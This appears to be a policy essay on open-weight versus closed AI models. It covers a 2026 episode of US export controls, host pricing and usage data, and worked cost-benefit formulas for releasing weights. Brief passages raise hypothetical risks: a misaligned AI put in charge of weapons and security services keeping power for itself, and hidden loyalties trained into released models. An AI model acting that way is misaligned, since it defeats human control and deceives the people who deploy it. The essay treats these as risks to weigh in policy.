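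On June 26, two weeks after the order, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more mildly that the company had told the government which partners were participating. OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages but not to need approval for each customer. It cooperated but objected that the arrangement should not become the long-term default.

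| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order that tells agencies to build a process for vetting advanced models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
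| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly |

The executive order of June 2 had ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Ten days later, critics were calling the controls on Anthropic a licensing system under another name. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the restrictions on OpenAI ended after CAISI tested GPT-5.6. There was still no permanent process, so neither company could have predicted what it would have to do to release its model.

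### How users and foreign governments responded

Some customers started looking for a second option. Haitham Mengad, whose startup makes AI music tools, told Dawn that Fable 5 had been so useful that losing it made him think of a drug. He called the episode a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter on June 14 warning that the order deprived cyber defenders of their best tools.

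Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the routing service OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, so cost probably explains more of the decline than fear of a cutoff.

The immediate damage was modest. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and that most European businesses did not need the best model. The easiest replacement for Fable 5 was therefore another closed American model. However, the government restricted OpenAI's next release a week after the article appeared.

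Foreign leaders were more concerned about the precedent. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said his country would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. According to DW, the United States refused a British request for an exemption. The European Commission said the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). By August, Britain was studying what it would lose if cut off from the leading American models.

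Few of these governments treated downloading an open model as sufficient. The French AI and Digital Council defended open weights against what it saw as growing hostility, but also wanted Europe to have its own computing power and frontier research.

### Chips and the next model

Publishing weights does not distribute the chips needed to run them. The German economist Clemens Fuest, as cited by DW, estimates that the United States controls 75% of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15% and Europe less than 5%. If all three had the same weights, the United States could still run at least 15 times as many copies as Europe. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei argued in August, for this reason, that open weights merely shift power to whoever has the most chips.

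The best reply is that people can escape dependence without matching the strongest country. A hospital needs only enough computing power for its own work, and a government only enough for its essential services. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so open weights greatly reduce the number of chips a country must own before it can refuse a foreign supplier.

This works only if the country controls the machines that run the model. A company that rents them from an American cloud provider could lose access to them through the same kind of order that stopped Fable 5. The United States has also restricted chip exports, and the Biden administration's rules treated much of eastern Europe less favorably than western Europe. Chips that a country already owns are harder to withdraw than a service, but the country may have trouble buying more.

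A model's weights also don't give people the means to train a successor. AI Frontiers reports that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defense budget, and still had weaker models than OpenAI and Anthropic in June. Most countries lack a laboratory equipped to improve published weights. The independence a download provides therefore loses value as newer models appear, unless someone keeps publishing competitive ones. This may matter little for tasks that models already do well, such as translating documents, but it matters much more in cyber defense, where an old model may miss attacks planned with a new one.

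### When the strongest models stay closed

The danger that Davidson and his coauthors describe comes from AI more capable than anything available to the public. Publishing models that are several months behind the best closed ones does not remove the plotters' advantage, but it limits how long that advantage lasts, so they would have to act before everyone else caught up. A short lag is reassuring if seizing power takes years.

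A short lag is less reassuring if AI speeds up its own development. By Mozilla's September estimates, closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. If automated research shortened the doubling time for closed models from 5.5 months to one while the lag stayed at 4.4 months, they could complete tasks about 21 times as long (2^4.4). That would give the company's leaders a much larger advantage, which they could increase further by keeping their best model to themselves. Davidson counts automated AI research and fast progress among the factors that make coups more likely.

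As supporters of openness can argue, a society with good open models is probably better prepared than one with none, since auditors, courts and journalists could use them to detect fraud or intrusions. But rules about who may use a company's strongest internal model address the risk of a sudden seizure of power more directly than releasing an older model's weights does.

### Dependence on the publishers

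Most of the leading open-weight models come from a few laboratories in China, so one government could stop much of the supply. CFG, a European think tank, warns in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models would replace one dependency with another. It judged that Mistral, Europe's leading developer, was 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese systems. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as strong as Mythos are risky, China won't want them to be open either. Alibaba's decision to keep its full flagship Qwen model private and China's draft export rules have since made his prediction more plausible.

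The American order took Fable 5 away from people who were already using it. China could block future releases, but models that people had already downloaded would keep working, so a European user would have time to find another supplier. Open weights also no longer depend on China alone, since Meta and Amazon made large releases in the autumn, although both companies are subject to the American government, which restricted Fable 5.

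A developer can also influence a model that others run privately, for example by training in a political slant or a hidden loyalty before release. Having the weights makes these easier to look for, but researchers can't guarantee that they will find them all.

### Authoritarian governments and the power to refuse

Authoritarian governments can download open models too, and use them to read private messages or write propaganda. License terms are unlikely to stop them. CFG cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes even though the license forbade it. China has its own laboratories and would lose little if American companies published nothing. A smaller dictatorship with no laboratory gains more from a free model, particularly if it can run the model without a foreign company noticing.

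The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that democracies have this problem as well. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance because it controlled access to the model. If Anthropic had published the weights, officials could have run the model without its permission. Keeping a model closed can therefore limit a government's power if the developer is willing to refuse government requests.

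Supporters of openness reasonably reply that a society should not rely on one company's conscience. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing, and another company might agree to the same request. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told DW that safety "cannot depend on a single firm's goodwill on a given week." But this reply supports laws against abusive surveillance at least as strongly as it supports open weights, because open models let citizens do more for themselves but don't stop the police from reading their messages.

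### Amodei and Sacks on regulation

In August 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, argued publicly about whether regulation spreads power or concentrates it. On a podcast that Sacks cohosts, another investor, Gavin Baker, had claimed that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense," according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that only it could easily follow and that would eliminate smaller rivals and open models.

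Amodei replied in a post on X on August 15. He disagreed that the only choice is between regulation that entrenches a few companies and wide distribution that keeps them in check. He argued that institutions can also disperse power, and gave the court system as an example. He wrote that AI naturally concentrates power, with or without regulation, because better models need more computing power. He wanted rules that address AI's dangers, constrain the largest companies and leave room for open weights. He also supported an industry body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and pointed out that Anthropic had backed rules that exempt smaller developers.

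Sacks answered that a regulator would become a "DMV for AI," after the state offices where American drivers wait for their licenses, and that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead without similar limits. He said Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute," while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize." Kahn sided with Amodei and pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules.

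Amodei's argument about chips is more convincing than Sacks's reply. As Kahn reports it, Sacks doesn't explain how open weights would disperse power when so few organizations can train the largest models or run them widely. Kahn's comparison with restaurants also shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But restaurants don't need billions of dollars of equipment, so we can infer little from the number of restaurants about how many AI developers would survive the same regulatory burden.

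Sacks's worry is strongest when the government itself misuses its authority. The June order took effect at once, and its letter to Anthropic gave no specific reasons. Courts can correct such an order only after someone challenges it, and the government lifted this one within 18 days. Amodei thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would have helped Anthropic in June. It would do little to protect foreigners if American law allowed the government to exclude them, whereas an open model would still protect them.

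Both men also have interests at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Sacks invests in technology companies. The order is awkward for both Sacks and Anthropic. It came from the administration Sacks had served, and according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), some technologists blamed Anthropic's warnings for provoking it.

### Why the argument can persuade people who expect catastrophe

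A person can think AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe and still prefer open weights, because a permanent dictatorship would also be a catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20% and the chance that a small group uses AI to seize permanent power at 10%, and assume the two outcomes are equally bad and do not overlap. If open releases raised the first chance to 21% and lowered the second to 7%, that person should favor them. If open releases raised the first to 25% and still lowered the second to 7%, they should oppose them. The choice depends on how much open releases change each risk, which a high starting estimate doesn't determine.

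The two risks are also connected. If developers learn to make AI obey whoever controls it, an AI takeover becomes less likely, but the people in control become more dangerous. Plotters who don't trust other humans would have to let AI systems run weapons and security services with little supervision, and a misaligned system in that position could keep the power for itself. Preventing small groups from seizing power may therefore make an AI takeover less likely.

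Buterin, for example, combines these concerns. He fears that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, but he thinks the armed forces, which governments usually exempt from safety rules, are most likely to be responsible. Limiting civilian access would do little to restrain them. If legal liability proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years in an emergency.

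In one version of his plan, industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies approved it every week, with at least one of the bodies independent of any military. A single approval would cover all these chips, so no government could keep its own running while stopping everyone else's. Consumer computers would be exempt, so people could keep running small open-weight models during a pause. This would protect them from the authorities, but it would also leave any dangerous small model in circulation.

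The argument has little force for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, whoever owned it. It is most persuasive to people who think AI could be catastrophic but humans have a fair chance of keeping control of it. Even they could reasonably support open release of ordinary models but want access to the strongest ones shared among several independent institutions rather than given to the whole public.

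## What broad access is worth

Fear of losing access explains only part of the demand for open-weight models. Many users want a capable model at a low price, and some want to do things that no closed service allows, such as running a model offline, which requires a copy of the weights. Users who want a low price may not need open weights, because the developer of a closed model can also charge less.

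### Open access and cheap access

From July 27 to August 14, 2026, OpenAI sold two of its closed models, Terra and Luna, at large discounts. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only about a tenth for Sol, which was not discounted. Cheap closed access can therefore reach many more people, at least while the discount lasts. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) estimates that mid-tier models deliver 90% of the best models' capability at a sixth of the cost.

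Other benefits depend more on having the weights. The data center operator Digital Realty built its internal chat tool on open-weight models and never sends customer data to outside closed models, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. The telecom company AT&T fine-tunes open models on its own data. Its data chief, Andy Markus, says they match or outperform closed models on the tasks AT&T trained them for.

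| What the user wants | What a closed service can offer | What published weights add |
|---|---|---|
| A low price | Discounts and small, cheap models, for as long as the developer chooses | Other companies can sell the same model for less |
| Privacy | A promise not to keep requests | The data never leaves the user's machines |
| Offline use | Only what the developer builds into an app or device | Anyone can install a model that fits |
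| Deep modification | Fine-tuning by the developer's methods | Any method, and the user keeps the result |
| Independent hosting | Only hosts that the developer approves | A choice of hosts, or the user's own servers |

A provider's promise not to keep their requests is enough for many companies. Peter Walker, who analyzes usage data for OpenRouter, reports in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that providers there offer this promise on models that account for 93% of the platform's tokens.

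ML6, a consultancy, finds that running a model privately saves money only for certain kinds of high-volume work, because hosting companies charge so little. It sees the main value in customization, resilience and control over data.

### Why hosts push the price down

Suppose a server costs $30 an hour to rent and processes 100 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost 30 cents. A host that charges $1 per million tokens for an open-weight model keeps 70 cents. A rival with the same weights can charge 90 cents and keep 60, and the two can keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the server, the staff and an ordinary profit. The developer of a closed model competes with other models, but nobody else can offer the same model at a lower price.

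The number of hosts for open models has multiplied in 2026. Walker reports that the number of endpoints serving traffic on OpenRouter, each a combination of a model and a host, rose from about 330 in January to 1,342. About 77% of requests go to models with more than one host. For three popular open-weight models, customers paid 43% to 89% less than the list price implied.

The host with the lowest list price was often not the cheapest. AI agents resend the same long context at every step, and a host that stores its earlier work on that context can charge a fraction of the normal price to process it again. Failed requests also raise the cost. If a request costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time, each successful answer costs $1.25 on average. Some hosts compete with a flat fee instead. *Featherless launches fixed-fee GLM 5.2 private cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one that sells a private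 copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for $7,500 a month.

Competition can't keep prices below the cost of computing for long. On August 16, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open model's list price. Other hosts could keep charging the old price if it covered their costs. If it didn't, DeepSeek had been subsidizing its users, who could not have counted on the old price lasting.

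### Use and savings in 2026

The best usage data come from gateways such as OpenRouter. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers requests through its gateway in June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports Vercel's figures for August, and Banyan Hill, an investment newsletter, reports Vercel's figures for September.

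The last column gives the average price per token of open-weight models relative to closed models. This is (*s*/*t*) ÷ ((1 − *s*)/(1 − *t*)), where *t* is the open-weight share of all tokens and *s* is the open-weight share of spending.

| Gateway and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Share of spending | Price relative to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June | 29% | Under 4% | About 10% or less |
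| Vercel, July | 36% | 8.6% | 17% |
| Vercel, August | 56% | 14% | 13% |
| Vercel, September | 71% | 23% | 12% |
| OpenRouter, late September | About 60% | 26% | 23% |

Customers of both gateways shop around, so open models' share of the wider market is probably lower. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) notes that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June. Vercel also values every request at list price and counts only four Chinese laboratories as open-weight developers. Both gateways benefit when customers want many models. But OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60% as cheap Chinese models spread (Asplund, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, 2026), so its interest in low prices is mixed at best.

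A large share of tokens can overstate the share of useful work. On OpenRouter, agents use about 131 trillion tokens a week, compared with 18 trillion for people, and much of the agents' total is repeated context. Spending is a better sign of what customers value, but it misses part of the benefit. Someone who would have paid $10 for a task but pays $1 gains $9 that spending figures don't include.

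A token from an open-weight model also doesn't show that the customer needed open weights, since it may have come from the developer's own service. Walker provides a way to estimate how much use depended on them. Open-weight models produce 60% of OpenRouter's tokens. About two-thirds of those come from Chinese-built models, and American hosts serve 44% of the tokens on Chinese-built models. Multiplying the three shares gives about 18% of all OpenRouter's tokens. The customers behind that 18% used a Chinese model without sending their data to a Chinese company, and doing so generally requires published weights.

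In September, Mozilla put the best open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at 30% of Claude's price, and three points behind the leading closed model at 60% of that model's price. These are prices per token, which can exaggerate the saving per task, as they did for Kimi K3. Mozilla also calculates that the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 60 in 45 months, halving roughly every 7.6 months. Better chips and cheaper closed models contributed to the fall, and nobody has worked out how much of it is due to openness.

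Mozilla advocates for open models, so its less favorable findings about them are particularly believable. In its survey with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaint, from 27% of respondents, was the cost of infrastructure or computing.

The digital bank Revolut has reported one of the largest savings. David Abitbol, who runs its AI operations, said at a conference in New York that the bank had moved about 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Z.ai's GLM, which it hosts itself, and cut its coding bill by about 90%. Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa* reports that the system uses 56 Nvidia B200 chips and costs 30 cents per million tokens, about a tenth of what Revolut paid before.

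The bill and the price per token could both fall to a tenth only if engineers used about as many tokens as before. But Revolut had also removed their token limits to get them to use AI more, so at least one of the figures is probably rough. The saving leaves out cloud costs, staff and monitoring, and Abitbol did not say whether Revolut owns or rents the chips. CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely* cites an estimate that buying them would cost $1.7 million to $2.2 million, or about $850 to $1,100 per engineer. Some engineers had been spending $1,000 to $10,000 a month on Claude Code, so a large saving is plausible even if 90% is too high.

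Abitbol also reported that engineers spent 60% less time writing code and finished changes in 70% less time. Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* points out that Revolut did not separate the effect of the new model from the effect of lifting the token limits. Claude without limits might have produced the same improvement at a higher price. Smaller companies would struggle to copy the setup. At first, GLM took about 14 seconds to start answering, and Revolut's engineers needed months to bring that below two seconds.

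Other large companies are also shifting to open models, without publishing their savings. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that SAP replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with open-weight ones, and that nearly six in ten executives in a Capgemini survey plan to use more open-weight models. Companies often change such plans when prices change.

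### Uses that closed products serve poorly

Few companies have a commercial reason to build good speech recognition for te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's Indigenous people. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, describes a broadcaster in the country's far north that builds its own speech models. Such a group can start with a published speech recognition model trained on other languages and fine-tune it on local recordings with correct transcripts. It can then test the model on speakers it left out of the training, correct the transcripts and train again. With a closed service, the group would have to persuade the developer to add the language, and probably hand over its recordings.

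The broadcaster's license keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The case therefore supports local control of AI more than it supports publishing everything, and the people involved evidently distinguish between the two.

Krikorian's second example is an app that farmers in East Africa use to photograph a cassava leaf and find out which disease it most likely has. The app works without a phone signal because the model's weights are on the phone. A model with 10 million parameters, a plausible size for this task, takes up 10 megabytes at one byte per parameter. Kimi K3's files are about 156,000 times as large. A company could also put a closed model in such an app, so the farmer doesn't need published weights, but they matter more to an agronomist who wants to adapt the model to another crop and can't pay a company to do it.

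In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, so researchers can check what the model learned from. The consortium used public money and did not need any company to publish a frontier model.

Krikorian gives no figures for how many people use these systems or how accurate they are, and he picked them to introduce a report that favors openness. Still, token counts miss this kind of benefit, because a model running on a farmer's phone doesn't appear in a gateway's data.

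### Whether the benefits need the strongest models

A critic of open release can welcome all three projects and still oppose publishing a frontier model, since none of them needs one. Much commercial use doesn't need one either. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi ranked the tokens used on OpenRouter by the intelligence of the model that produced them, and found that even the token at the 90th percentile came from a model well below the best available. "Most agent work isn't hard," the software founder Dhruv Amin told Gillin (2026) in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*.

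But some customers do pay for stronger open models. In July, open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway more than doubled, and over 90% of that growth went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose new models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Vercel found that companies were using these models for work they had previously given to closed ones. Releasing a near-frontier model therefore gave these customers something that cheaper open models had not.

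A release's benefits, like its harms, should be measured by what it adds to existing models. Suppose existing open models can do 85% of a company's tasks and a new one can do 90%. The release adds 5% of the tasks, plus any savings on the rest. A developer who counts all 90% as a benefit, but subtracts the harm older models could already do, is using two baselines. Supporters of openness sometimes make this mistake, and opponents make the reverse one when they count every possible misuse but only the added benefits.

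### Who pays for the next model

Competition among hosts helps users but makes it harder for a developer to recover the cost of training. If a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 per million tokens after running costs, the developer breaks even after 500 trillion tokens. If competition cuts that margin to 20 cents, the developer needs 5,000 trillion. For comparison, OpenRouter's total traffic in late September was 164 trillion tokens a week.

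The evidence on whether this is already reducing developers' income is mixed. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway has halved since December to about 32 cents of every dollar, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. But OpenAI's share rose from about 9 cents to 15 over the same period, so not every closed developer lost share. A developer whose share falls can also still earn more if the market is growing.

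Lower prices can lead people to use so much more AI that total spending rises, an effect called Jevons paradox. Fortune (2026) reported this effect in June, when spending on language models had doubled since late 2025 even though token prices had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. But Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that token spending by customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, jumped 42% in July and then grew only 1.5% across August and September, although their token use kept rising. A few months of data from one company can't show whether spending will stay flat, but if it does while prices fall, developers will have to finance more expensive training runs in some other way.

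Developers can also respond by making their models less open, for example by restricting large hosts, as Moonshot's license does, or by keeping their best models private. Users who count on free weights may therefore be relying on someone else's willingness to lose money.

### How each view counts the same gain

Skeptics count nearly all of these benefits in favor of release. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, calls open models infrastructure for start-ups. He expects most of AI's value to come from applications, and most of those to be built on open models. He would tighten controls on biological materials instead of restricting models. He also dismisses fear of catastrophe as a niche view in Silicon Valley, though the survey that Scher and colleagues cite suggests this fear is fairly common among AI researchers.

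Skeptics who expect AI to spread slowly should expect its benefits to arrive slowly too. Ramp found that Sundays accounted for 6.3% of businesses' weekly token use in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in late 2025 and close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Employees apparently still start most AI work at these companies. This fits the skeptical account of adoption, but it also means that delaying a release by a few months may sacrifice less benefit than enthusiasts for open models expect.

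A moderate counts only the benefit that people couldn't get from a safer alternative, such as a version of the model without virology knowledge. That version would serve Revolut's engineers almost as well, so publishing the full model would add little for them, even if its total benefit is large.

People with the high-risk view can value the cassava app and the Māori speech models as highly as anyone. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would leave existing open models in use, so Revolut could keep its present system and would give up only later improvements. But people with this view also see fast adoption as a drawback. Cheap models increase demand for chips and data centers, and a company that has rebuilt its work around AI has a reason to oppose limits on the next model. If low prices instead reduce frontier developers' revenue, they could slow the development these people fear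 most. Someone who wants AI to slow down therefore can't tell from the price alone whether an open release helps or hurts that goal.

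## A worked calculation of the three verdicts

People who reach opposite verdicts on an open release usually agree that it would do some good and some harm. Simple arithmetic can show how large the good or the harm would have to be to change a verdict. The amounts and probabilities below are invented for illustration, except those credited to a source.

### The formula

Suppose that if a developer keeps a model's weights private, someone else will publish an equally capable model *T* years later. Releasing the weights now brings open access forward by *T* years, and the value of the release is

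*V* = *T* × (*b* + *gL* − *hL*)

Here *b* is the yearly benefit of open access beyond what a closed service provides, and *L* is the loss in a catastrophe. The release adds *h* to the yearly probability of catastrophe, for example by helping terrorists, and subtracts *g* from it by spreading power or helping defenders. Multiplying each probability by *L* gives an average yearly loss, so a 1% chance each year of losing $10 trillion counts as $100 billion a year.

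The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists four benefits of openness: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and the diffusion of power. Wider adoption belongs in *b*, and diffusion of power mostly in *g*. Scrutiny and research can go in either, depending on whether they lead to better products or prevent a catastrophe, but each gain should count only once.

If *b* is $100 billion, *L* is $10 trillion and *g* is zero, the break-even value of *h* is *b*/*L*, or 1% a year. A release does more good than harm if it adds less risk than that.

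| Illustrative estimate | *h* | *g* | Result per year | Result if *T* is six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.1% | 0 | +$90 billion | +$45 billion |
| Moderate | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High-risk | 5% | 0 | −$400 billion | −$200 billion |
| High-risk, with a large protective effect | 5% | 6% | +$200 billion | +$100 billion |

The moderate's estimate is at the break-even point, so a small change in it can decide the verdict. At 0.8% the release gains $20 billion a year, and at 1.2% it loses $20 billion. This is why a moderate wants to test each model.

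The last row describes someone who expects great danger and still favors release. With *g* at 6%, the break-even value of *h* rises to 7%. Fear of a permanent dictatorship could lead someone to this view. A skeptic can also oppose release. If *b* were only $5 billion because few people needed the model, even an *h* of 0.1% would produce a net loss of $5 billion a year.

If the other quantities stay constant, *T* changes the size of the result but not its sign. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to AI gains at most a few months. A short delay shrinks the result whether it favors release or restriction, so it isn't by itself a reason to release. Four months at the high-risk estimate would still cost $133 billion. Kapoor and Narayanan also need to show, and do argue, that restriction itself does serious harm, for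 example by creating a licensing system that gives governments lasting control over what people may publish.

### How the size of the catastrophe changes the verdict

If each life is valued at $10 million, a loss of $10 trillion is equivalent to a million deaths. The break-even risk depends heavily on the number of deaths assumed.

| Deaths | *L* | Break-even *h* − *g*, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | 10% |
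| 1 million | $10 trillion | 1% |
| 10 million | $100 trillion | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | $80,000 trillion | 0.000125% |

As *L* grows, the ordinary benefit matters less, and the verdict comes to depend almost entirely on whether *h* is larger than *g*. For extinction, even a benefit ten times as large would raise the break-even risk only to 0.00125% a year. Two people who both take extinction seriously therefore have to settle their disagreement by arguing about whether a release makes extinction more or less likely, not by measuring how much money open models save.

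The median skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over the 77 years from the study to 2100, that is about 0.0016% a year, roughly 12 times the break-even figure for extinction. With *g* at zero, even someone with that forecast should favor a release only if they think it accounts for less than about a twelfth of the total risk. That is easy to believe of a typical model released a few months early, but less easy to believe of the first release to make some new danger possible.

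The median concerned participant's 20% works out to about 0.3% a year, more than 2,000 times the break-even figure. To support the release, that participant would have to think it contributed almost nothing to the risk, or that it also prevented a catastrophe of similar size. Many releases of weak models would pass even this test.

### Where an estimate of *h* could come from

An analyst can calculate *h* from smaller quantities instead of guessing it directly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm if it does. It makes this estimate with and without AI, then multiplies the difference by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public closed service and can be higher for open weights.

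Suppose ten groups a year would attempt an attack without AI, each with a 0.02% chance of success, for a total of about 0.2%. With a public closed model, 20 groups would try, each with a 0.03% chance, for a total of 0.6%, so AI adds 0.4 percentage points. If open weights have an exposure factor of 3, AI adds 1.2 points instead, and *h*, the difference between open and closed release, is 0.8 points. With a factor of 4, *h* is 1.2 points. The break-even point is 1%, so a modest disagreement about the exposure factor, which nobody has measured well, is enough to reverse the verdict.

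Forecasts are another source. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed experts and superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median estimate among 46 experts was 0.3% for 2028. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if developers had to keep frontier model weights closed and prevent users from bypassing safeguards, and synthetic DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

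Those measures together removed 0.85 percentage points. The survey does not show how much of that came from closed weights alone, so 0.85% gives a sense of scale but is not an estimate of *h*. If closed weights accounted for all of it, a release would still be slightly worthwhile for an epidemic that killed a million people, where the break-even point is 1%. It would be clearly worthwhile at 100,000 deaths and clearly harmful at ten million. Experts who agreed on the probability of an epidemic could therefore still disagree about the release.

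### Delay while defenders improve

The danger a model adds may fall as people fix software, stockpile vaccines or screen DNA orders. Suppose a release would make a model available three years early and add 3% risk in the first year, and defenders halve the risk each year. With the same *b* and *L* as before, the release would lose $200 billion in the first year and $50 billion in the second, then gain $25 billion in the third. Releasing now would lose $225 billion in total, while waiting two years to release would gain $25 billion.

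A two-year delay works only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, which is unlikely while open models trail closed ones by only months. A two-month delay might achieve the same reduction where defenders can act within weeks.

The risk can also rise after release. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that later improvements may give an open model abilities that were not evident when its developer tested it. Defenders then have to improve faster than the people modifying the model.

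*The Oracle's Gambit* supports delaying release in the case of software. In its simulation, giving a new model to defenders first was better than releasing it to everyone at once in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was highest for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which brought the largest jump in hacking ability. A head start helps because the simulated attacker can prepare an attack on a flaw faster than the defender can deliver a fix. But the simulation assumes that withholding the model leaves attackers a generation behind, which may not hold if they can steal it or get an equivalent elsewhere.

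The simple formula uses the same *T* for everyone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses different values for attackers and defenders, since a state agency may be able to steal the weights or distill the model, while a small hospital has to wait for a public release. In the paper's illustrative baseline, skilled attackers need about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders need about 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. If the model were equally useful to both groups, withholding it would therefore delay defenders more.

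Petty criminals complicate this result because they usually have no other way to get the model. A release gives them nearly all of the model's capability, so *h* may come mostly from them even if a hostile state gains nothing. Commey also points out that safeguards may still deter casual users even if experts can remove them.

A private period for defenders helps only if they deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as

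*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protections, *λ* the rate at which attackers obtain substitutes, and *τ* the length of the period in years. If defenders need five months on average and attackers just over a year, as in Commey's baseline, a six-month period succeeds about 60% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, even a full year succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps. A developer who announces a delay should therefore be able to name what defenders will have finished by the end of it.

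### The value of waiting

Because a developer can't undo a release, waiting has a value that the formula omits, even if defenders aren't improving.

Suppose the developer thinks *h* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.7%, and *T* is one year. The average is 0.9%, slightly below break-even, so releasing now is worth $10 billion on average. Now suppose three months of testing would reveal which figure is right. If *h* were 1.7%, the developer would keep the weights private and lose nothing. If it were 0.1%, the developer would release them and gain $90 billion a year for the remaining nine months. There is a 50% chance of that gain, so waiting is worth about $34 billion on average, more than three times as much as releasing now.

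In this example, waiting is better only because the release can't be undone. If the developer could withdraw the weights after three months, releasing now and withdrawing them if necessary would be worth about $36 billion, slightly more than waiting. Developers can withdraw a closed service, which is one reason they can be less cautious about launching one.

In economics, a real option is the ability to postpone a decision until more is known. *Real Option AI* (2025) applies the idea to AI companies' product releases in general and finds that companies frequently make small changes they can undo, and more rarely make changes that are harder to reverse. Publishing weights is extremely hard to reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues call for rigorous cost-benefit analysis of releases, citing their irreversibility.

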